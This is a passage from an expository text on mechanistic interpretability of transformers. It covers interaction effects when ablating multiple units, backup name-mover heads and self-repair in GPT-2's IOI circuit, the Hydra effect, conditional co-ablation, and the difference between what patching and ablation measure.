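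Whether two units appear to interact also depends on the metric. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a logit difference of 8, and each of two units contributes 4 of it. Removing one unit leaves 4 and removing both leaves 0, so there is no interaction in logits. The usual training loss for such a choice is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the logit difference. It is 0.0003 in the intact model, 0.018 with one unit removed and 0.693 with both removed. Removing both units therefore raises the loss by about 19 times the sum of the increases from removing each alone, and the pair looks like OR although neither unit stands in for the other. This happens because the loss curve is nearly flat when the model is confident and gets steeper as its confidence falls.

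### Sets of three or more

For a larger set T, the same idea gives the Möbius formula:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) D(R), summed over all subsets R of T

Here |T| is the number of units in T, and D of the empty set is 0. For three units the formula becomes

I(*abc*) = [D(*a*) + D(*b*) + D(*c*)] − [D(*ab*) + D(*bc*) + D(*ac*)] + D(*abc*)

The three-way interaction I(*abc*) is the amount by which I(*ab*) changes when the experimenter also removes *c*. With these definitions, the joint loss for any set is exactly the sum of its single losses and all the interactions within it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive this decomposition for patching several components at once. They point out that circuit studies routinely rank components by their single scores and then ablate whole sets, although the single scores may not predict the effect of ablating the components together.

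Testing every pair can also miss an interaction. If any one of three units is sufficient for the output, removing one or two of them does not change the output, so every pairwise interaction is 0. Removing all three lowers the output by 1, so I(*abc*) is +1. If the output instead requires all three units, removing any number of them lowers it by 1, so each pairwise interaction is −1 and I(*abc*) is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. The third-order term is +1 under both rules, so its sign does not distinguish AND from OR as the sign of a pairwise term does.

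The number of terms grows quickly.

| Heads in GPT-2 small | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (one layer) | 66 | 220 | 4,096 |
| 26 (the IOI circuit) | 325 | 2,600 | about 67 million |
| 144 (all heads) | 10,296 | 487,344 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Researchers therefore usually stop at pairs or triples. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) kept only the single and pairwise terms when approximating Shapley values, which average a unit's contribution over many combinations of units. However, the paper measured the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, not a loss from ablation. Its finding of "redundancy" means that the heads' patterns share information, which does not show that the model can do without one of the heads.

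### The Sprague effect

A second lesion sometimes undoes the harm of the first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, after James Sprague, who reported it in cats in 1966. After he removed much of the visual cortex on one side of the brain, the cats stopped responding to objects in the opposite half of their visual field. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head, on the undamaged side, and the cats began to respond to objects in that half again. The usual explanation is that the cortical lesion had deprived the colliculus on its own side of excitation, leaving it inhibited by the other side of the midbrain, and that the second lesion removed this inhibition.

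A two-unit version of this is the rule "*a* OR NOT *b*", in which *b* suppresses the output unless *a* is on. Removing *a* produces a loss of 1, while removing *b* or both units produces no loss. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, the same as under AND, even though AND requires both units and this rule can produce the output without either. A reader therefore needs the three losses as well as the interaction to tell the two cases apart. An experimenter who removed only *a* would conclude that it was essential to the behaviour, when it is essential only while *b* is present.

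Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, found a similar reversal in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. Their units are rows of an MLP's last weight matrix, each of which determines what the MLP adds to one coordinate of the residual stream. In layer 7, zeroing row 161 raised the model's loss by 287.2%, and zeroing row 749 raised it by 2.2%, but zeroing both raised it by 2.1%. A bug that failed to restore the weights between runs could produce the same pattern, so they repeated the measurements with separate code and in both orders, and got the same values each time.

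Row 227 in the same layer was even more important, with a loss increase of 698.9% on its own. The three possible pairs behaved in three different ways:

| Rows zeroed | Sum of single increases | Joint increase | Interaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 |
| 161 and 227 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 |

Tzanakakis and colleagues offer no mechanism for the reversal. The weights associated with rows 161 and 749 point in broadly similar directions, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the rows cancel because they do opposite things. Of the 19,900 pairs of large rows in that layer, this pair was the most closely aligned.

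Something like the Sprague effect also occurs with much larger sets of units. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with their values from prompts with unrelated names, the logit difference on the IOI task fell by 3.68. It fell further when they replaced only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. So once the circuit's outputs have been replaced, replacing those of the other 118 heads as well restores some of the logit difference.

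### What makes an interaction large

The same four-run comparison works for a single unit and the rest of the model. One run changes the unit, one changes everything that reaches the later layers around it, one changes both and one changes neither. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that if the later computation is smooth, the size of this interaction is at most

‖δU‖ × ‖δR‖ × K

Here ‖δU‖ is the size of the change in the unit's output between the two prompts, ‖δR‖ is the size of the change in everything that bypasses the unit, and K is the maximum curvature of the later computation over the region in question. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the later layers only add the two contributions.

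The size of an interaction depends partly on the intervention. For six heads of the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched value gradually from its clean to its corrupted state, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Patching between prompts that differ in one small respect can therefore make a strongly coupled network look additive, because it barely changes the network's activations.

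### Units that matter only together

The clearest OR-like pair in the recent literature comes from DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in masked stretches of DNA. Tzanakakis and colleagues tested it on 256 windows of the human genome. In layer 9, zeroing row 264 raised the loss by 0.0218, and zeroing row 294 raised it by 0.0064. Zeroing both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the separate increases, so someone who ablated only one row at a time would have judged both unimportant.

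The interaction was +2.0118 with the rows zeroed but only +0.0528 with the rows halved. If it scaled with the size of each change, halving both would have cut it only to a quarter, so the damage must set in rather abruptly. Because the metric was loss and not a logit difference, some of the interaction may come from the shape of the loss curve.

Tzanakakis and colleagues then tested whether including interactions helps a model predict the effects of ablations it was not fitted to. They took ten rows with unusually strong activations, including these two, and measured the loss for 118 combinations of them. They fitted an additive model, with a term for each row, and a pairwise model that added a term for each of the 45 pairs. On 20 held-out combinations with the rows halved, the additive model explained 52% of the variation and the pairwise model 89%. With the rows zeroed, the figures were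 58% and 79%. Summing the losses measured for single rows was less accurate than always predicting the average, at least with the rows halved.

The pairwise model had the smaller average error in all 100 alternative divisions of the data. Its largest pair term was for rows 264 and 294, although the data did not include the run that zeroed only those two. These results are good evidence that the interaction is real and useful for prediction in this model. They don't show how common such pairs are, since the rows were chosen for their extreme activations. Tzanakakis and colleagues present the case as an existence proof.

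In the IOI circuit, many heads seem to depend on one another in the AND-like way. On the standard account, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that one name has appeared twice, S-inhibition heads pass this on, and name-mover heads copy the other name to the output. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose ten heads from the circuit and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 combinations of kept and mean-ablated heads. They used 30 prompts and repeated this with five random seeds.

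With the other nine heads ablated, restoring name mover 10.0 (head 0 of layer 10) lowered the logit difference by 0.24. Restoring name mover 9.9 lowered it by 0.05, and restoring head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, lowered it by 0.02. In the most favourable combination of other heads, restoring the same three heads raised it by 0.78, 0.53 and 0.44, respectively.

For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues computed the interaction in all 256 settings of the other eight heads and kept the largest positive and largest negative values. Between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads, the largest AND-like interaction averaged 0.383 and the largest OR-like one 0.003. Between the duplicate-token head and the induction head, the AND-like value was 0 and the OR-like value 0.226. These results fit the standard account well, because S-inhibition heads depend on the signal from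 an induction head, while duplicate-token and induction heads can each supply the same information.

Their broader conclusion, that activation patching barely detects heads such as 10.0 and 9.9, is too strong. Their single-head score comes from restoring one head to a model that lacks nine others. A unit that depends on others will always look useless in that test, but ablating it from the intact model might show a large effect. The pair scores are also maxima over 256 settings, so they measure the strongest interaction rather than the typical one.

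The scores also depend on which heads are in the set. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to all 26 heads of the circuit, the single score of head 9.9 fell from −0.05 to −0.53, and its best gain rose from 0.53 to 2.04. AND-like interactions outweighed OR-like ones in 204 of the 325 pairs. Their results also do not support their claim that heads with the same role mostly substitute for one another. Among the ten heads, AND-like interaction averaged 0.272 and OR-like interaction 0.165 for pairs of name movers, and the averages for pairs of S-inhibition heads were 0.200 and 0.039.

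### Joint effects below the sum

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated units three at a time in Geneformer, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The units were features, directions in the residual stream identified by a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder). Each of the eight triplets had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven triplets, all three features related to the same biological pathway, such as cell division. For each triplet, Kendiukhov ablated every combination of the three features in 200 cells and measured the change in features at layer 17.

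Ablating three features together had less effect than the sum of their single effects in 4,703 of 5,000 cases (94.1%). The joint effect was about equal to the sum in 290 cases and greater in 7. For triplets from one pathway, it averaged 59% of the sum, compared with 74% in an earlier study of pairs. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant, that the redundancy increases as more features are involved, and that there are no logic gates that need several features at once.

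In the two-unit example, by contrast, the joint loss is above the sum of the single losses under OR, where the units are interchangeable, and below it under AND. Under AND, the joint loss is half the sum for two units and a third for three, so the ratio falls with each added unit, as it did in Geneformer. The experiment would therefore have counted AND gates, which Kendiukhov reports as absent, as redundancy.

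Kendiukhov reports that ablating the third feature added very little once the other two were gone. This is consistent with redundancy, but it could also result from a chain of features. If the layer-0 feature drives the layer-5 feature, which in turn drives the layer-11 feature, then ablating any one of them does all the damage, and ablating another adds nothing. Taking one feature from each of three successive depths is a good way to find such chains.

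Some of the shortfall may not be interaction. The ratio divides the size of the joint effect by the summed sizes of the single effects, ignoring their signs. If one ablation raises a layer-17 feature by 1 and another lowers it by 1, additive effects give a joint change of 0, so the ratio is 0 even though there is no interaction. There is also some evidence against the redundancy reading. If features overlap because they carry the same pathway's information, triplets from a single pathway should have lower ratios than triplets that mix pathways. The one mixed triplet had a ratio of 56%, slightly below the 59% average for single-pathway triplets, although a single triplet is weak evidence.

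"Redundancy" has a natural but different meaning in each of these papers. Kendiukhov uses it when removing another unit adds little further harm, while Aghilar and colleagues use it when restoring another unit adds little further benefit. The two papers therefore apply the term to opposite patterns.

| Source | Word for the AND pattern | Word for the OR pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Aghilar and colleagues | synergy | redundancy |
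| Kendiukhov | redundancy | synergy |
| Tzanakakis and colleagues | sub-additive | super-additive |

### Neurons whose effects nearly add

Interactions can also be small. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, developed a quick way to rank MLP neurons by their contribution to a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. The ranking scores each neuron separately, so it is useful only if the effects roughly add. The 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B form about 61 billion pairs, too many to test, so Liu and colleagues ablated all 105 pairs of the 15 top-ranked neurons in each of four models. They measured the average logit of words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus that of words that begin compliance, such as "Sure".

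In Qwen3-4B, the interaction averaged 2.2% of the joint effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 6.4% for neurons in the same layer and 25.9% for neurons in different layers. In the other two models, the single effects were too small to distinguish from noise, so the test was uninformative. For a perfect AND pair, the interaction is as large as the joint effect, so the Qwen3-4B result is strong evidence against AND-like dependence among that model's top neurons.

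Liu and colleagues also measured interactions between top neurons in different layers, using 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. For each of 16 prompts, they compared the sum of the interactions with the "single-neuron deficit", which is what the single-neuron scores miss. If pair interactions explained this deficit, the two should correlate across prompts, but the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interactions are noisy and not coherent, and that an additive ranking is a sound first approximation.

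That conclusion is reasonable for choosing which neurons to ablate, but weaker as a claim about coupling. With 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.6. Noisy interactions can also be large, and large ones with opposite signs, like those in SmolLM2, would partly cancel in the sum.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neurons in the same layer must be exactly additive, because they all read the same input and ablating one leaves the others' activations unchanged. But the neurons' effects on the output can still interact if the later layers are nonlinear. The two DNABERT-2 rows are in the same layer and neither changes what the other writes, yet ablating both does 72 times the expected damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the 15 neurons were in the last layer, where little besides the final rescaling can make them interact.

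Results from another model fall in between. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) searched for IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five pairs of names. Three of the circuits contained both an attention head and an MLP. In each of these, Khemais zeroed one head and one MLP, separately and together. The interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% of the sum of the separate effects. Only the names and the chosen units differed, so a single percentage would not describe even this one model.

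Khemais also looked for a rule that would predict an interaction's sign from the single effects and did not find one. The network's structure is a reason to doubt that a simple rule exists. When two units are in different layers, removing the earlier one changes the later one's input. The interaction depends on the size of that change and on how the later unit responds to it, and neither single effect measures either factor.

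The near-additive result for Qwen3-4B is compatible with the DNABERT-2 pair because Liu and colleagues' 2.2% average covers only pairs in which at least one neuron had a clearly measurable effect by itself. Two units that can fully replace each other have no such effects, so this criterion would have excluded them. Any search that begins with large single effects misses these units and backup heads, whose single effects are the most misleading.

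## Backup components and self-repair

Researchers found backup heads while checking whether they had missed any heads that matter for the IOI task. When they removed the three heads that seemed to produce the answer, the model still produced it, because other heads that had contributed little before replaced most of the lost contribution. Removing a single unit can therefore have little effect even if that unit does a great deal in the intact network.

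### The IOI circuit, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For example, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and has to complete "John gave an apple to". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They attributed most of this computation to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

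At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend back to the first "John" and add a signal to the residual stream that the name is a repeat. *Induction heads* supply the same signal by another route, with the help of *previous-token heads*. At the final word, "to", where the model predicts the next word, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject", here John) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on to the *name-mover heads*, which then attend less to "John". The name-movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two *negative name-mover heads*, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the model's loss when it is wrong by making it less confident.

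Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes and holds the other heads fixed. Three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) had a large positive direct effect on the logit difference, and the researchers called them name-movers. Two other measurements support this label. On average, the heads gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers passed the residual stream at a name through each head's output weights, the name was among the top five predicted tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

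### Removing the name-movers

Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name-movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching in the ablated model, other heads were now writing the correct name to the output. They picked eight of these, using a threshold they call arbitrary, and named them *backup name-mover heads*. The two negative heads also opposed the correct name less than before, and 10.7 now favoured it.

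*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains the change in the negative heads. These heads attend to a name that earlier heads are already promoting and lower its logit. When the experimenters replaced the name-movers' input to these heads with activity from prompts about unrelated names, the heads stopped distinguishing between the two names, with an average difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Removing the name-movers therefore also removes the cue for suppressing "Mary".

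A circuit can match the intact model's behaviour without the backup heads. A smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the full model to keep agreeing when the same heads are removed from both. The smaller circuit did much worse on this test when they removed random heads or whole groups. The 26-head circuit did well on those removals, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made it differ from the full model by up to 3.09, so some of the model's backup components lie outside the circuit.

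In terms of the four premises, the locality premise fails here, because heads that the experimenters did not touch changed their activity.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small developed backup components because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups to form. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

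They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer, and the total effect on that logit of replacing the layer's output by resample ablation. They expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect implied, since it also deprives later layers of their usual input. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect implied.

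To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of the later layers. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

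Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. After ablations in earlier layers, the attention response was larger. At layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs, so the logit recovered mostly because they suppressed it less, not because another component took over.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to separate the two cases. Its output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u, and an experimenter sets x to 0.

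- Under *erasure*, f = −x. The output is 0 before the ablation and 0 after it.
- Under *self-repair*, f is 0 while x has its normal value and becomes u when x does not. The output is u before the ablation and u after it.

Removing x has a total effect of 0 under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, x never influenced the output, whereas under self-repair it produced the whole output until the experimenter removed it. Real layers fall between these extremes, and the total effect alone does not show where.

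### How partial and noisy self-repair is

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from selected tasks to ordinary text. They ablated heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of training data, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

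If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete. For the same head, it varied greatly from token to token, ranging from almost no compensation to overcompensation, where removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, such as head 14 of layer 20 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the damage from ablation.

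Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm to circuit research, because researchers usually only need to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit. A few heads matter far more than the rest, and they would still stand out if self-repair hid half of their effect. The IOI name-movers are an exception, since self-repair hid nearly all of their effect. Rushing and Nanda also say it is unclear what the "true effect" is of a head that has a large direct effect but is perfectly repaired.

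### Rescaling and erasure

Some self-repair involves no other head or neuron. Before a transformer converts the final residual stream into logits, a normalisation step (LayerNorm or a close relative) divides the stream by a number S proportional to its length. A head that promotes the correct answer tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that is left. For a head with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

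change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The ablation takes away 0.51 and the rescaling adds 0.20, so the logit falls by only 0.31.

Among the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

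The other mechanism they studied is *anti-erasure*, in which a later neuron normally cancels part of what a head adds to a logit but stops doing so when the head is ablated. In the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most for an ablated head usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 MLP neurons each, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible vary, and for the head studied in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions, and these shifts largely cancelled out. An experimenter therefore cannot remove a fixed list of "repair neurons"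 and expect later ablations to be free of self-repair.

### Conditional co-ablation

If backups have little effect in the intact model, the obvious way to find them is to remove the units they stand in for and test the remaining units again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a general method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and tested it on the IOI circuit.

On the prompts tested, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 2.57. Zeroing the three name-mover heads together lowered it by 0.28, and zeroing the eight backup heads together lowered it by 0.30. These drops are close to the respective sums of the single-head effects, 0.30 and 0.37, so an experimenter who studied only one group would have found almost no interaction among its heads. Zeroing all 11 heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, 1.9 times the sum of the 11 single-head effects.

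Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name-movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups tripled their contribution, which accounted for about half of the compensation. The rest came from the 133 heads outside the backup group, including the two negative name-movers, whose negative effect Wang and colleagues had already seen shrink. Even with all 11 heads ablated, about half of the original logit difference remained.

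The method scores each remaining head u by how much its importance grows when the experimenter removes a chosen set S:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u with S removed) − E(effect of ablating u with S intact)

An "effect" here is the list of changes in the logits of all tokens. Its size, E, is the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it, averaged over prompts. Raising every logit equally therefore counts as no effect. Computing E doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The change in u's effect equals the sum of all the interactions, of every order, between u and members of S, so the method measures their total without testing each subset.

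Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their example has a primary path q, a backup b and an irrelevant unit n. The output is

base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is the contribution that produces the right answer. In the intact model q = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, and n does not appear at all. Both units are active, ablating either changes nothing, and the output's derivative with respect to each is 0. Once the experimenter removes the primary path, q = 0 and the bracket equals b. Ablating b now destroys the answer, while ablating n still does nothing. Any score that uses only a unit's own activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact model must rate b and n equally.

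The result does not cover evidence from a unit's weights, the positions it attends to or its correlations with other units, all of which are available from an intact model and are informative in GPT-2 small. The documented backups there gave the correct name 5.8 times as much attention, on average, as other heads did.

### How well the method finds backups

Gong and colleagues evaluated the ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best intact-model baseline, a gradient-based estimate of ablation effects, reached 0.665, and ordinary single-head ablation reached 0.603. Measuring importance only after removing the name-movers, without subtracting importance before the removal, gave 0.758.

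The ranking scored 0.941 overall but was less accurate at the top, where only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were backups. Six of the eight backups were in the top 20. Ranking heads by their attention to the correct name in the intact model scored 0.96 without any ablation, but this requires knowing in advance what a name-mover attends to.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether removing any three important heads would disturb the model and expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Freezing the normalisation factors at their values in the intact model raised the name-mover score to 0.983, so rescaling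 does not explain that result.

The benchmark is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name-movers, as conditional co-ablation does. Gong and colleagues addressed this by defining a second group of backups from the intact model alone. They chose heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads in this group were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this group, and single-head ablation scored 0.444.

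To test whether the top eight heads in their ranking support the answer, they removed the name-movers and froze those eight heads at their intact outputs, so that the heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads and 0.57 for the documented backups. Freezing the heads picked by the gradient-based score lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup, so a larger drop does not mean a better list of backups.

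In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers together with the top eight heads, and compared the logit difference with the one they got by removing the name-movers and the documented backups. The two differed by 0.99 on average, which they call a close match. With random heads in place of the top eight, the gap was 1.24, so the top eight did only modestly better on this measure.

The evidence from other settings is weaker. In 12 experiments on GPT-2 small, covering four types of removed heads, Gong and colleagues tested whether a head's score predicted how much it contributed to repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12.

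In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then the ten heads that the method ranked highest. Removing those ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, and 6.7 times as much on average across model families. But the gradient-based score, which had done poorly on the IOI backups, averaged 6.9 times in the same test. The damage also does not show that the ten heads were backups, because removing heads that already mattered in the intact model would cause it too. These results therefore suggest that the method finds important heads, but do not show that it finds hidden ones better than scores computed on the intact model do.

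### Whether a backup has the function before it is needed

On the IOI task, a backup name-mover makes little difference in the intact model, so it barely has a function there in the weakest sense of the word. It may still perform the name-moving operation, though this varies among the eight heads. Wang and colleagues found that four of them already attended to and copied names much as name-movers do. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. One favoured "John", and one attended to the second "John" and lowered its logit.

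Head 10.6 is one of the four that resemble name-movers. In the intact model, it already placed 29% of its attention on the correct name and added 0.07 to the logit difference. After Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers, it added 0.21. It seems to work the same way as before but with a larger output, so it is more accurate to say that it became important than that it acquired a new function.

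Rushing and Nanda observed that, on more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names while the model is intact. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, the backups began to move names on the IOI task too. "Backup" therefore describes a head's relation to a particular task and a particular set of removed heads, and the same head may be a primary name-mover on another sentence.

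This explanation does not fit all eight heads, since the one that favoured "John" before the removal was not already acting as a name mover. Wang and colleagues did not examine these less regular heads closely. The cutoff for the group was arbitrary, so some of them may be included only because their contribution happened to exceed 2%.

### Whether repair is a function or a side effect

A language model never loses an attention head in ordinary use, so it is puzzling that it has backup heads. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can compensate, but they have no direct evidence for this. Alternatively, compensation may be a by-product of what the units do anyway, and nothing in the network has the function of repair.

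Rescaling is the clearest by-product of the ablation. The normalisation step divides by the length of the residual stream vector, and removing the head shortens that vector. Anti-erasure is also a by-product if the neurons normally restrain the model's confidence, since removing the head leaves less confidence to restrain.

Ahmad and colleagues extend this argument to self-repair in general. They use their dose scale, on which +1 leaves a unit's true-or-false signal intact, 0 neutralises it and −1 reverses it. After setting the dose for the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict, they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to it. They fitted a straight line for each unit:

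contribution = own + γ × dose

A unit that switched on only when the signal was lost would produce a bend instead of a straight line. For 68 of the 81 units, the slope γ was reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Of the 68 units, 52 had negative slopes, meaning they contributed more to the correct verdict as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights and conclude that ablation merely releases opposition that was already there. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

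The straight lines are good evidence against an emergency switch, at least for this task. Consistent with this, Gong and colleagues found that the average effect of ablating a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.104, as they scaled the name-movers down in four equal steps. But a negative slope does not show that a unit opposed the answer in the intact model. A head with own = 2 and γ = −1 adds 1 to the answer normally and 2 when the signal is neutral, so it meets the formal definition of a counterweight but behaves like a backup. The documented IOI backups follow this pattern as a group, and their contribution rises from +0.57 to +1.68.

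These papers also disagree about how much rescaling matters, though their figures are not directly comparable. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, measured as a share of the later units' response on one task. Rushing and Nanda's figure is 30%, measured as a share of the ablated head's direct effect on ordinary text.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a different by-product explanation for heads that compensate for a removed head, which they call the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer refines it. Several heads can move a name, and the first one to do so leaves less for the others to do. If an experimenter removes that head, the name has not yet been moved when the stream reaches the next capable head, so that head moves it without needing to detect any damage.

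Some heads behave as this hypothesis predicts. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium back into that head's own input, the head's direct effect shrank, as if its work were already done. But the direct effect of other heads grew, and the researchers had the impression that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired at all. They regard the hypothesis as speculative and think it may apply only to tasks that several layers can perform.

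The evidence so far suggests that self-repair is a by-product, since the known mechanisms all operate in the intact model and the measured responses are gradual. But a gradual response could also have survived training because it made the network more robust, and ablating a finished model cannot rule this out. Researchers could instead penalise compensation during training, as Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity, and check whether the model learns less well.

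## Which accounts of a unit an experiment can tell apart

Running more ablations on fully trained models would measure self-repair more precisely but would not show whether it is only a by-product. Measuring a quantity accurately from limited data is what statisticians call *estimation*. Whether self-repair is only a by-product is a problem of *identification*, which asks whether any amount of such data could single out one answer.

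An experiment identifies an answer if its results, together with stated assumptions, rule out every rival. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, uses *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate. For example, compare the OR rule with a rule under which the output is always 1. Starting with both units on, ablating *a* alone or *b* alone leaves the output at 1 under either rule, so ablating one unit at a time cannot tell the rules apart. Ablating both units can, because the output then falls to 0 under OR and stays at 1 under the other rule.

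### Patching measures a contrast and ablation a level

Researchers often report patching and ablation together as two measurements of a unit's importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they measure different quantities even when units do not interact. In the theorem's idealised model, each unit adds a number to a score, and the network answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Suppose a unit adds p on a prompt whose answer is A and q on a prompt whose answer is B. Patching the unit from the first prompt into the second changes the score by p − q. Zeroing the unit on the second prompt changes the score by −q, regardless of the first prompt.

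Khemais uses this to construct a case in which patching any one unit flips the answer but ablating any one unit does not. In the two-unit case, each unit adds 1 on the A prompt and −½ on the B prompt, so the B prompt's score is −1.

| Intervention on the B prompt | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −½ − ½ = −1 | B |
| Patch one unit from the A prompt | 1 − ½ = +½ | A |
| Zero one unit | 0 − ½ = −½ | B |

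An experimenter who only patches will conclude that either unit is sufficient to change the answer, while one who only ablates will conclude that neither is necessary for it. Both are right, and their conclusions conflict only if each also claims to have shown how important the unit is. Ablation can also have an effect where patching has none. If a unit adds −2 to the score on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but zeroing it raises the B prompt's score by 2.

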